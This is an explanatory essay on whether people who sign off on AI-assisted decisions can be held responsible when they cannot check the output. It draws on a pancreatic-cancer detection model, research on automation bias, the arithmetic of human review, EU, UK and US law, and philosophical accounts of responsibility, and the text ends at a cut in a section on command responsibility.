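# Human Responsibility for the Final Decision When Humans Cannot Check the Output

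## What responsibility, checking and automation bias mean

Human responsibility for the final decision is the principle that, when an AI system advises on a decision, a person makes that decision and remains responsible for it. Laws, professional codes and company policies contain versions of it, especially in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes do serious harm. The principle assumes that the person can tell a right output from a wrong one and will step in when the output is wrong. That assumption is doubtful for a growing range of AI systems, because some outperform the people who approve their outputs and others produce more than anyone has time to check.

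REDMOD, a model Mayo Clinic developed to find pancreatic cancer, shows how difficult it can be for humans to check an output. It searches abdominal CT scans for changes in tissue texture that come before a visible tumour. Its developers tested it on scans that radiologists had originally read as normal. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection* (2026), their paper in the journal *Gut*, reports that REDMOD identified 73% of the scans from patients who later developed the cancer, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who looked at the same scans identified 39%. Most of the model's predictive power came from texture measurements on mathematically filtered versions of the image, which the paper describes as "subvisual". In one outside group of 539 patients without the cancer, REDMOD correctly cleared just over 81%, according to BMJ Group, the journal's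 publisher, so about 19% would have received a false warning. REDMOD is not yet in routine use, and Mayo Clinic is now studying how clinicians could work with it.

Suppose a hospital adopts such a system and becomes its deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. A radiologist there opens the scan of a man with newly diagnosed diabetes. The pancreas looks normal to her, but the software rates his risk as high. She must decide whether to send him for further tests and sign the report. The pancreas would usually look normal to her whether the warning was true or false.

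### Five senses of "responsible"

Suppose she reports the scan as normal, and sixteen months later the man has pancreatic cancer. Whether she is responsible for the delay depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. The courts held him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*.

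The radiologist is certainly a cause of the delay, but others can be too. Porter and colleagues count as a cause any necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that definition, the managers who bought the software are causes, and so are the engineers who set the warning threshold, if it produced so many false alarms that she discounted this one. The software can also be a cause, but on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot carry legal or moral responsibility, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.

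Reading scans and signing reports is also her role. Porter and colleagues propose that a properly assigned duty of this kind should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to examine the scan carefully meets these criteria, but a duty to confirm the texture analysis by eye does not, because no radiologist could do this.

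Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article about criminal law, illustrates it with a driver who damages a parked car. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an explanation and can fairly criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. The explanation may remove the blame, for example if the driver swerved to miss a child, or if the steering failed although the driver had maintained the car well. According to the article, people owe such explanations in everyday morality even for accidents that were not their fault. The radiologist owes her patient an explanation too, and she can say that the pancreas looked normal and that the software often raises false alarms. But she cannot say why *this* warning seemed false, except that the pancreas looked normal, as it usually does whether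 a warning is true or false.

Blame goes further than answerability, and philosophers usually say it depends on control and knowledge. When nobody meets the usual conditions for blame for a harm, they call this a responsibility gap. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty for it, and it can exist without fault. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence. So a court may order the hospital to compensate the patient even if nobody there deserves blame. The patient may also reasonably blame a doctor whom no court would penalise.

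A policy that "the clinician remains responsible" could mean any of these. Tognazzini (2013) lists most of them in *Responsibility*: "it's your job, your doing, your liability, your fault." An institution can assign the job and the liability by writing a rule, but the rule cannot put anyone at fault or give them the means to answer well for the decision.

### What it takes to check

No report goes out without the radiologist's signature. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person in this position to a gate. They contrast this with a switch, a person who stands outside a process that runs by default and can redirect it. Someone who approves every output without judging it is still a gate, but Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight. They argue that effective oversight requires an ability to assess the system that is at least partly independent of it.

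Evaluative capacity is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. It can be measured with two rates: the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person overrides, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs that they override. A person shows evaluative capacity when their catch rate is higher than their false override rate. A reviewer who overrides a tenth of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones has no evaluative capacity, and neither does one who overrides nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, treats the second case as a warning sign that the operator is not reviewing the output of a machine known to make errors.

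Measuring either rate requires ground truth, the correct answer known independently of both the AI system and its reviewer. For the REDMOD scans, it came from what happened to the patients later. Where ground truth would come too late or not at all, an organisation can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewers notice. Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. They had run generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, or had seen evidence of it and misread it.

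People fail to check for different reasons, which need different remedies. A reviewer may lack the skill to do the task herself, even with enough time and the whole file. Training can help if she keeps practicing. To maintain her skill, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would require scheduled unaided work and regular measurement of the share of deliberately planted faults she catches.

Reviewers can lack time because they have too many cases as well as because deadlines are short. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI tools triple the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%. More staff or fewer cases would help here, but more training would do little.

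A skilled and unhurried reviewer may still lack information, because the evidence she needs is not in a form she can use. This is the radiologist's main trouble. The pixels are on her screen, but the pattern in them is too fine to see. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a search for cues, and list poor interface design and poor presentation among the things that hide those cues. A better display might help the radiologist, but the pattern may mean nothing to a human eye at any magnification.

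### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without enough checking. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes an older description of it, in which people accept computer output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor orders an invasive test because of a false warning that the rest of the file contradicts. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the aid failed to report it. For example, REDMOD gave no warning for 27% of the scans that preceded a cancer. A radiologist who assumed that a scan without a warning was clear might stop looking and miss a cancer she would have found alone.

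Comparing people's work with and without software reveals automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that displays safety alerts to people writing prescriptions. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. Participants whose software failed to show an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no software, so they had stopped making checks that they were able to make. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. People are also least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

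Following a wrong output is therefore not always automation bias. A doctor who could have caught the error but did not look has failed to use her ability to evaluate the output. If she looked as hard as anyone could and still had no way to tell, she lacked that ability, at least for that case. Both cases may leave the same record, a wrong output with a signature under it, but urging people to be more vigilant can help only in the first.

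### The arithmetic of review

Even a reviewer with real evaluative capacity can make decisions worse. Let *e* be the AI system's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, *r* the share of caught errors that she then puts right, and *f* her false override rate. The system gets a share *e* of cases wrong; she catches and repairs *cr* of those, which leaves *e*(1 − *cr*). It gets the remaining 1 − *e* right, and she overrides a share *f* of them. If each such override turns a right answer into a wrong one, then

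final error rate = *e*(1 − *cr*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review lowers it only if *ecr* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if the reviewer repairs more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches and corrects 40% of its errors but also overrides 3% of its right outputs. The system makes 50 errors, of which she corrects 20 and leaves 30. Overriding 3% of the 950 right outputs adds 28.5 new errors, so the total rises from 50 to 58.5. She is about thirteen times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, so she can clearly tell them apart. Her review still increases the number of errors because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one.

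The condition gets stricter as the system gets more accurate. The limits below are for a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and repairs every one they catch.

| AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer removes | False override rate above which review adds errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

Measured rates can fall well short of this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, into which the researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If they had overridden every output they disagreed with, and every override of an error had repaired it, their review would have helped only where the system was wrong in more than about 18% of cases. The experts also often recognised a problem without changing their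 own rating, so *r* can be well below 1.

The share of errors that reviewers catch also falls as the system improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on photographs of two different people that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. Even untrained reviewers caught some of these errors, and their review reduced false matches significantly across a range of settings. At the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches about one pair in 100,000, their catch rate fell by more than half. The few errors left at that setting are presumably the closest lookalikes. The rarity of errors also lowers the catch rate, since human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out.

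One response is to override less. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who receive AI advice and finds that they do better when they are generally willing to accept it, provided the system is more accurate than they are. With such a system, this could even work better than having a human and the AI judge separately and a human tiebreaker settle disagreements, although the people accepting the advice were poor at telling good advice from bad. There are then fewer errors, but the human decision adds very little.

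The formula counts all errors as equal, but in medicine they seldom are. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients scanned have an early, invisible pancreatic cancer, and that REDMOD performs as it did in the tests. It would correctly warn about 7 of them, miss 3, and raise about 185 false alarms, making about 188 errors in all. A radiologist who dismissed every warning and found no cancers herself would make only 10 errors, but she would miss every patient with cancer. On these figures, the warnings are worth following if a missed cancer is at least roughly 25 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is before anyone can say whether a review helps.

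### Three questions for any aid to review

Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. A developer might split a long task into pieces small enough for a person to check, or train a second AI system to point out flaws in the first one's work. Two systems might argue opposite sides before a human judge. In some fields, a system can supply a proof with its answer, and a simple program can check the proof. These methods are all meant to make judging an answer easier than producing it, so that supervision can keep up as systems become more capable. The same three questions apply to them as to simpler aids such as explanations, warnings and training.

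If a review aid raises the false override rate, it has to raise the catch rate by much more to improve the final decisions. Assuming reviewers fix every error they catch, each extra percentage point of false overrides cancels nineteen extra points of catches when 5% of outputs are wrong, and ninety-nine when 1% are wrong. Faster review and greater confidence don't show that an aid achieves this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

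A checking aid is more useful if it fails independently of the system being checked, because an aid that makes the same mistakes will approve them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI reviewers in place of people. A model that reviewed its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer but produced no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors and produced the only significant gain. Repairs followed 15% of the self-reviewer's rejections and 43% of the other reviewer's. This is one experiment without human reviewers, but it shows that a high detection rate alone can do little to improve accuracy.

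The reviewer must be able to act in time. Under the test in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the time available for the decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the action should run within limits that people set beforehand rather than wait for approval that nobody can give properly. The reviewer also needs the authority to act. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to standardise school grades in 2020. The regulator had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change the algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

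## What laws and professional rules ask of the human who decides

Rules on AI-assisted decisions make four main demands. They may require a person to take part in the decision, have the power to override the output, be able to review its basis, or answer for the result afterwards. Someone who cannot tell a right output from a wrong one can still take part, override the output and answer to a disciplinary board. Only the demand that she be able to review the basis comes close to requiring that she can judge the output.

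### Taking part in the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. To base the decision on sensitive data such as medical scans, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

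In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve every output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, but SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's formal decision counted, because the lender could not explain the score and the rules on automated decisions would not have covered the agency, which could.

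The SCHUFA test concerns how much the output influences the human, not whether the human can judge it. A loan officer who follows every score has probably left the decision to the software. An officer who overrides a tenth of the scores at random is no better able to judge them, but it would be harder to show that she draws strongly on them. An expert who checks every score and agrees with nearly all of them, because they are right, could look like the officer who never checks. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a comparable limit in *State v. Loomis*, which lets judges consider a risk score at sentencing but not treat it as decisive.

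The UK has rewritten its version of the article. Since 5 February 2026, a decision there counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, although stricter conditions remain for health and other sensitive data. But Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires them to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. "Meaningful" is otherwise largely undefined, and ministers can add detail through regulations.

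A loan officer who cannot judge the scores qualifies as "meaningful" oversight if the term covers anyone who looked at the file and could have changed the result. The EDPS's 2025 paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation, uses a stricter definition, under which oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a reviewer who adds more errors than she removes would not count, even if she can evaluate the system's output. The same difficulty arises when someone requests human intervention under Article 22C, because the article does not require the second person to have any evidence that the first one lacked.

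### Having the power to override

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses such as hiring, credit assessment, education and policing (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by safety legislation, including medical devices (Annex I). Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

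The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system advises on a human decision;
- interpret its output correctly, using the tools and methods available;
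- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

The last two points give the overseer power, but she could have that power without knowing when to use it. Monitoring and interpretation come closer to evaluative capacity, because detecting an anomaly requires knowing what normal performance looks like. But a system can give a wrong output while working normally, and REDMOD's false warnings are part of its expected performance. If 10 in every 1,000 patients scanned had an early cancer, about one warning in 27 would be true. A radiologist who knows this has interpreted the warning correctly, but she still cannot tell whether the warning about her patient is true.

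Article 14 also bars deployers of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. If two reviewers each independently rejected 40% of false matches, together they would block 64%. If each also wrongly rejected 3% of true matches, together they would block about 6% of those. The second reviewer adds less when both find the same lookalikes convincing.

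Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to use the system as instructed and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A strict reading of the competence requirement might stop a hospital from using REDMOD, because no radiologist can confirm its warnings by eye. Regulators seem more likely to accept medical training and knowledge of how to use the software, but a radiologist with both would still be unable to check the warnings.

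Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. REDMOD's correct warnings typically came more than a year before diagnosis, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would often delete them before it knew whether the radiologist had been right.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14, which mentions automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They question how the Act divides responsibility for countering it. Only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much people rely on a system. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the competence and support requirements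 in Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty.

Awareness is also a weak requirement if a provider can meet it with a paragraph in the manual. On a narrow reading of Article 14, the provider has to make awareness possible but doesn't have to ensure that the overseer is aware. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because the article also requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that providers should have to take measures that actually reduce automation bias. They also see a risk that providers could overcorrect, protecting themselves by encouraging people to distrust the system. If the system is accurate, that distrust could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

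Proving a breach would be difficult. A court could rarely tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it, and reconstructing the conditions in an experiment would usually be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at what the overseers had learned about automation bias or use time stamps to check whether the overseers paid enough attention. The experts would also need to know what the right decision was, and for some decisions there is no agreement on that. For example, a provider might promise that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If ten men and ten women apply and the software selects four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This fails the provider's test, but an overseer might still consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law, which depends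 more on context than on statistics, could support either view.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex III systems, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review), the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to a regulated product if that product's safety legislation gives equal or better protection. A separate duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies, but since July 2026 the Act has made clear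 that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Being able to review the basis

In the United States, the ability to review a recommendation helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

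1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

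Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device, and FDA can require the maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. So doctors may still use software whose recommendations they cannot review, but the maker and the regulator then do more of the work to establish that the software is safe and effective.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the data the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about her patient and point out missing data. In one FDA example, software matches the records of a patient with kidney failure to treatment guidelines. It meets the criterion because the doctor can read the guidelines and see how her patient fits them. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests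 follow-up after a mammogram. It does not meet the criterion because the doctor, though she has enough time and training, cannot see what information it took from the patient's record, whether its developers tested it on independent data, or which factors most influenced its suggestion.

If its developers disclosed all this, the mammogram software could meet the criterion without anyone measuring how many wrong suggestions doctors catch. FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum for the share of wrong suggestions doctors must catch. A doctor can apply a published guideline to her patient and compare the result with the software's. A list of the factors that influenced a trained model may expose an obvious mistake, such as the wrong age, but it doesn't give her a second result to compare with the software's.

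In 2022, FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Its January 2026 guidance, which is not legally binding, relaxed that position. According to the law firm Covington, FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA published the guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a version that keeps the same policy.

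Software for urgent decisions is still outside the exemption, but FDA now gives a different reason. In 2022 it treated urgency as a problem under the third criterion. The new guidance relies mainly on the fourth, because a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it.

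FDA also justifies this limit by citing automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently and cannot properly consider other information. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, objects that FDA cites only one article on the subject, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. Evidence from medicine, such as the experiment with prescribing software, supports the general concern about automation bias, but the claim about urgency needs separate evidence. If FDA is right about urgency, its remedy is stronger than the EU's. Article 14 aims to keep overseers aware of automation bias, whereas FDA withholds the exemption when a doctor would have too little time to act on that awareness.

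English public law requires public bodies, but not software makers, to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before making a decision. The authority for this duty to inquire is a 1970s case in which the House of Lords ruled against the education secretary, who had ordered a newly elected council in Tameside to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to councils' use of AI. A council that cannot explain where important inputs came from, or whether they were relevant and reliable, may struggle to defend its decision in court.

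The Tameside duty is to make a reasonable inquiry, which can leave the decision-maker unable to judge a particular output. A council that obtained the test results for a risk-scoring system and commissioned an independent check might well have met the duty, even if none of its caseworkers could tell which scores were wrong. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under a related principle, a public body with several options would still unlawfully restrict its own discretion if it reduced the choice to accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation.

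### Answering afterwards

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States, published a policy on AI in April 2024. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the policy, which makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and says physicians "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The policy allows that a physician may be unable to explain precisely how a complex system reached its recommendation, but it still requires her to interpret the output and justify her own decision.

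This can be a fair demand. Doctors rely on many laboratory tests whose chemistry they cannot explain in detail. They know roughly how often a test is wrong, and can repeat it or order a different one when the result does not fit the patient. Similarly, a doctor who cannot explain how an AI system works may be able to check a drug dose it recommends against a reference book. The policy allows for doctors who cannot explain an output, but seems to assume they can still judge whether to follow it. Ashoo, a physician, thinks the policy made sense in 2024 but doubts that doctors can still verify what AI tells them. He argues that looking up a summary's citations is easy enough, but checking whether its conclusion follows from all the evidence can mean repeating most of the work.

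Aviation's pilot-in-command rule also gives one person final responsibility, whereas product liability law and the American Medical Association's framework place responsibility on developers as well.

### One warning under six rules

Suppose the radiologist received her warning about the man with diabetes in a German hospital, an English public hospital or an American hospital. None of the rules would require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs she catches. They differ in whether they require her to be able to judge the warning or assume that she can.

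| Rule | What it requires in her case | Is evaluative capacity a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | If she draws strongly on the software, its warning may itself be the decision, and the hospital needs explicit consent or a suitable law | No. The test is how much the output influences her |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From August 2028, the provider must make effective oversight possible, and the hospital must choose a competent overseer | Yes, if "effective" means that she catches errors. Otherwise the Act assumes that she can |
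| UK GDPR Article 22C | Without her meaningful involvement, the hospital must provide the safeguards and meet the stricter conditions for health data | Only if "meaningful" means that she improves decisions |
| Tameside | The hospital must make reasonable inquiries before it adopts a policy of relying on the software | No. The hospital must inform itself, but she need not be able to judge each warning |
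| FDA's test | The software analyses a scan, so FDA regulates it as a device | No. Reviewability is a condition only for exempt software |
| State medical boards' policy | She must justify her decision and answer for harm | No. The policy assumes it |

In the American hospital, the FDA would review how the software performs across many patients, while a medical board would ask the radiologist about her decision for one patient. The results from many patients might justify following every warning, or every warning above a certain score, and she could give that as her reason for sending the man for tests. If she dismissed the warning because his pancreas looked normal to her, the board could fairly ask why she had trusted her own reading of the scan over software that finds cancers she would usually miss.

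## The view that whoever signs is responsible, able to check or not

The state medical boards' policy reflects an old view in law and philosophy that the person who signs for a decision is responsible for it, whether or not she could have checked it. People who hold this view can admit that a radiologist cannot see what REDMOD detects. But they argue that she took a job in which patients depend on her, and that people in responsible positions have always relied on work they could not inspect. A harmed patient also needs a person, rather than software, to turn to.

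### Responsibility that comes with the job

The simplest support for this view is Hart's idea of role responsibility. Under his definition, which Karin Boxer quotes in Pulman's collection, people who hold a distinctive place in an organisation are responsible for the duties that come with it, if those duties protect others' welfare or advance the organisation's aims. Hart also counted temporary roles. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each is responsible for their own task.

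Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are fairly complex duties that need care and attention over a long period. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty, but it is too brief and simple to be a responsibility. This helps the defender, because if so, the radiologist's responsibility is much larger than the act of signing. It includes reading the patient's history, comparing earlier scans, and making sure that someone acts on her report. She can do all of this without seeing the texture pattern that triggered the warning.

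But a radiologist can carry out every duty she is able to and still sign a report that misses a cancer. Unlike Hart's captain, who failed in his role by getting drunk, she has not failed in hers, so a defender of this view needs another reason to hold her responsible for the error.

### Answering for bad luck

Tony Honoré (1998) offers such a reason in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*. He argues that people are responsible for what they do, and that what they do includes results they never intended. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger is not to blame, but he should apologise, help the stranger up and get any injury treated. Honoré calls this outcome responsibility.

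Honoré's main argument is that people who control a situation and stand to gain from it must accept responsibility when it goes badly, just as they take credit when it goes well. No one knows for certain how their actions will turn out, so every action is partly a bet. Honoré adds that people need to own their failures to keep a sense of who they are. He cites Václav Havel, who as a detained dissident wrote to the prosecutor asking for his release. The authorities freed him and used the letter to discredit him. Havel blamed circumstances for years before he accepted the mistake as his own.

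On this argument, a radiologist who takes credit for the cancers she finds with REDMOD's help would also be responsible for the ones she misses. But Honoré's principle depends on control and benefit, and she may have little of either. In one of his examples, a competent motorist sets out from Oxford to Glasgow, and although luck plays a part, the motorist's skill makes a safe arrival likely. The radiologist controls whether the patient has more tests, but her skill does not help her tell a true warning from a false one. The hospital and the developer may also gain more from the software than she does. If burdens should follow benefits, much of the responsibility should then be theirs, and Honoré allows that organisations can be responsible too.

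Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), defends a kind of responsibility that requires less control. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener's example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The parents can demand an answer, and the driver owes them one even if they already know that he took every precaution. The answer can simply be that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

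To explain why, Kiener uses the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something does not disappear when a person fails to do it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, failing that, apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and once he has hit the child, the next best thing includes answering to the family. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, he would add an insult to the harm. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes but admits that the argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident shows nothing about his judgement and gives him no reason to act differently in future.

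If Kiener is right, many people are usually answerable for harm from AI. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and so are any testers, regulators and designers who contributed, although how strongly each is obliged to answer may depend on how much they contributed. This creates a practical difficulty, because victims cannot question everyone, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

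One solution is for people to take responsibility voluntarily. In earlier work, Kiener argued that people involved with an AI system could make themselves answerable for its harm simply by declaring that they were. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He now replies that these people were answerable all along, and that by volunteering they allow others to hold them answerable without injustice. A radiologist could do this by signing, which would mean agreeing in advance to be the person the patient can ask.

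This is probably the best argument for holding the signer responsible, but it supports less than many policies claim. A radiologist gives this permission freely only if she could have withheld it, and she may not have that choice if she must sign to keep her job. The hospital and the developer also remain answerable after she signs. Under Kiener's account, she can still escape blame by showing that she took due care.

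Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, gives a reason to count answerability without blame as responsibility, though some readers may not. He treats the ability to explain oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse, as the most basic kind of responsibility, and thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to blame. The explanation has to be intelligible, but it doesn't have to succeed. The radiologist can meet this standard, since she can give her reasons for dismissing the warning even if they turn out to be poor.

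### Tigard's case that nothing is missing

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the claim, made by some philosophers, that AI leaves harms for which nobody is responsible. According to the summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that if responsibility for a harm can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it cannot, and machines are not fit to bear blame either, he thinks the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, so there is still no gap. Tigard adds that society can hold designers, programmers or users to account after a harm, and can also correct the technology. He does not think the opacity of AI changes much, since adults often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions too.

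*Find the Gap* (2024) supports his last point. People often act with incomplete knowledge and control, and if that alone removed responsibility, nobody would be responsible for much.

Even if Tigard is right, he has not shown that the signer is responsible. She can't be blamed if nobody can, and if somebody can, it may not be her, since users are only one of the three groups he mentions. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) raises the further difficulty that correcting a neural network after it fails does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

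A defender could answer that signers are responsible because society holds them responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the disagreement about gaps to whether responsibility depends on a person's knowledge and control or on how people treat one another. Philosophers who take the second view still have to explain how a practice can be wrong. Young children would not become morally responsible if most people began to hold them responsible. The usual reply is that holding someone responsible must also be fitting, but then a hospital cannot make its radiologist blameworthy just by treating her that way.

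*Find the Gap* faults Tigard for not explaining what justifies these practices, and suggests that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. This may well be true of a radiologist who skips steps when she is tired. But holding her responsible is less likely to help her judge REDMOD's warnings, because she would typically wait more than a year to learn whether a warning was true, and the scan would still look normal to her.

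### Commanders and ministers

Armies and governments have long held people responsible for work they did not inspect. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that he neither ordered nor saw. This applies only if he had effective control of the troops, knew or should have known about the crimes under the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution.

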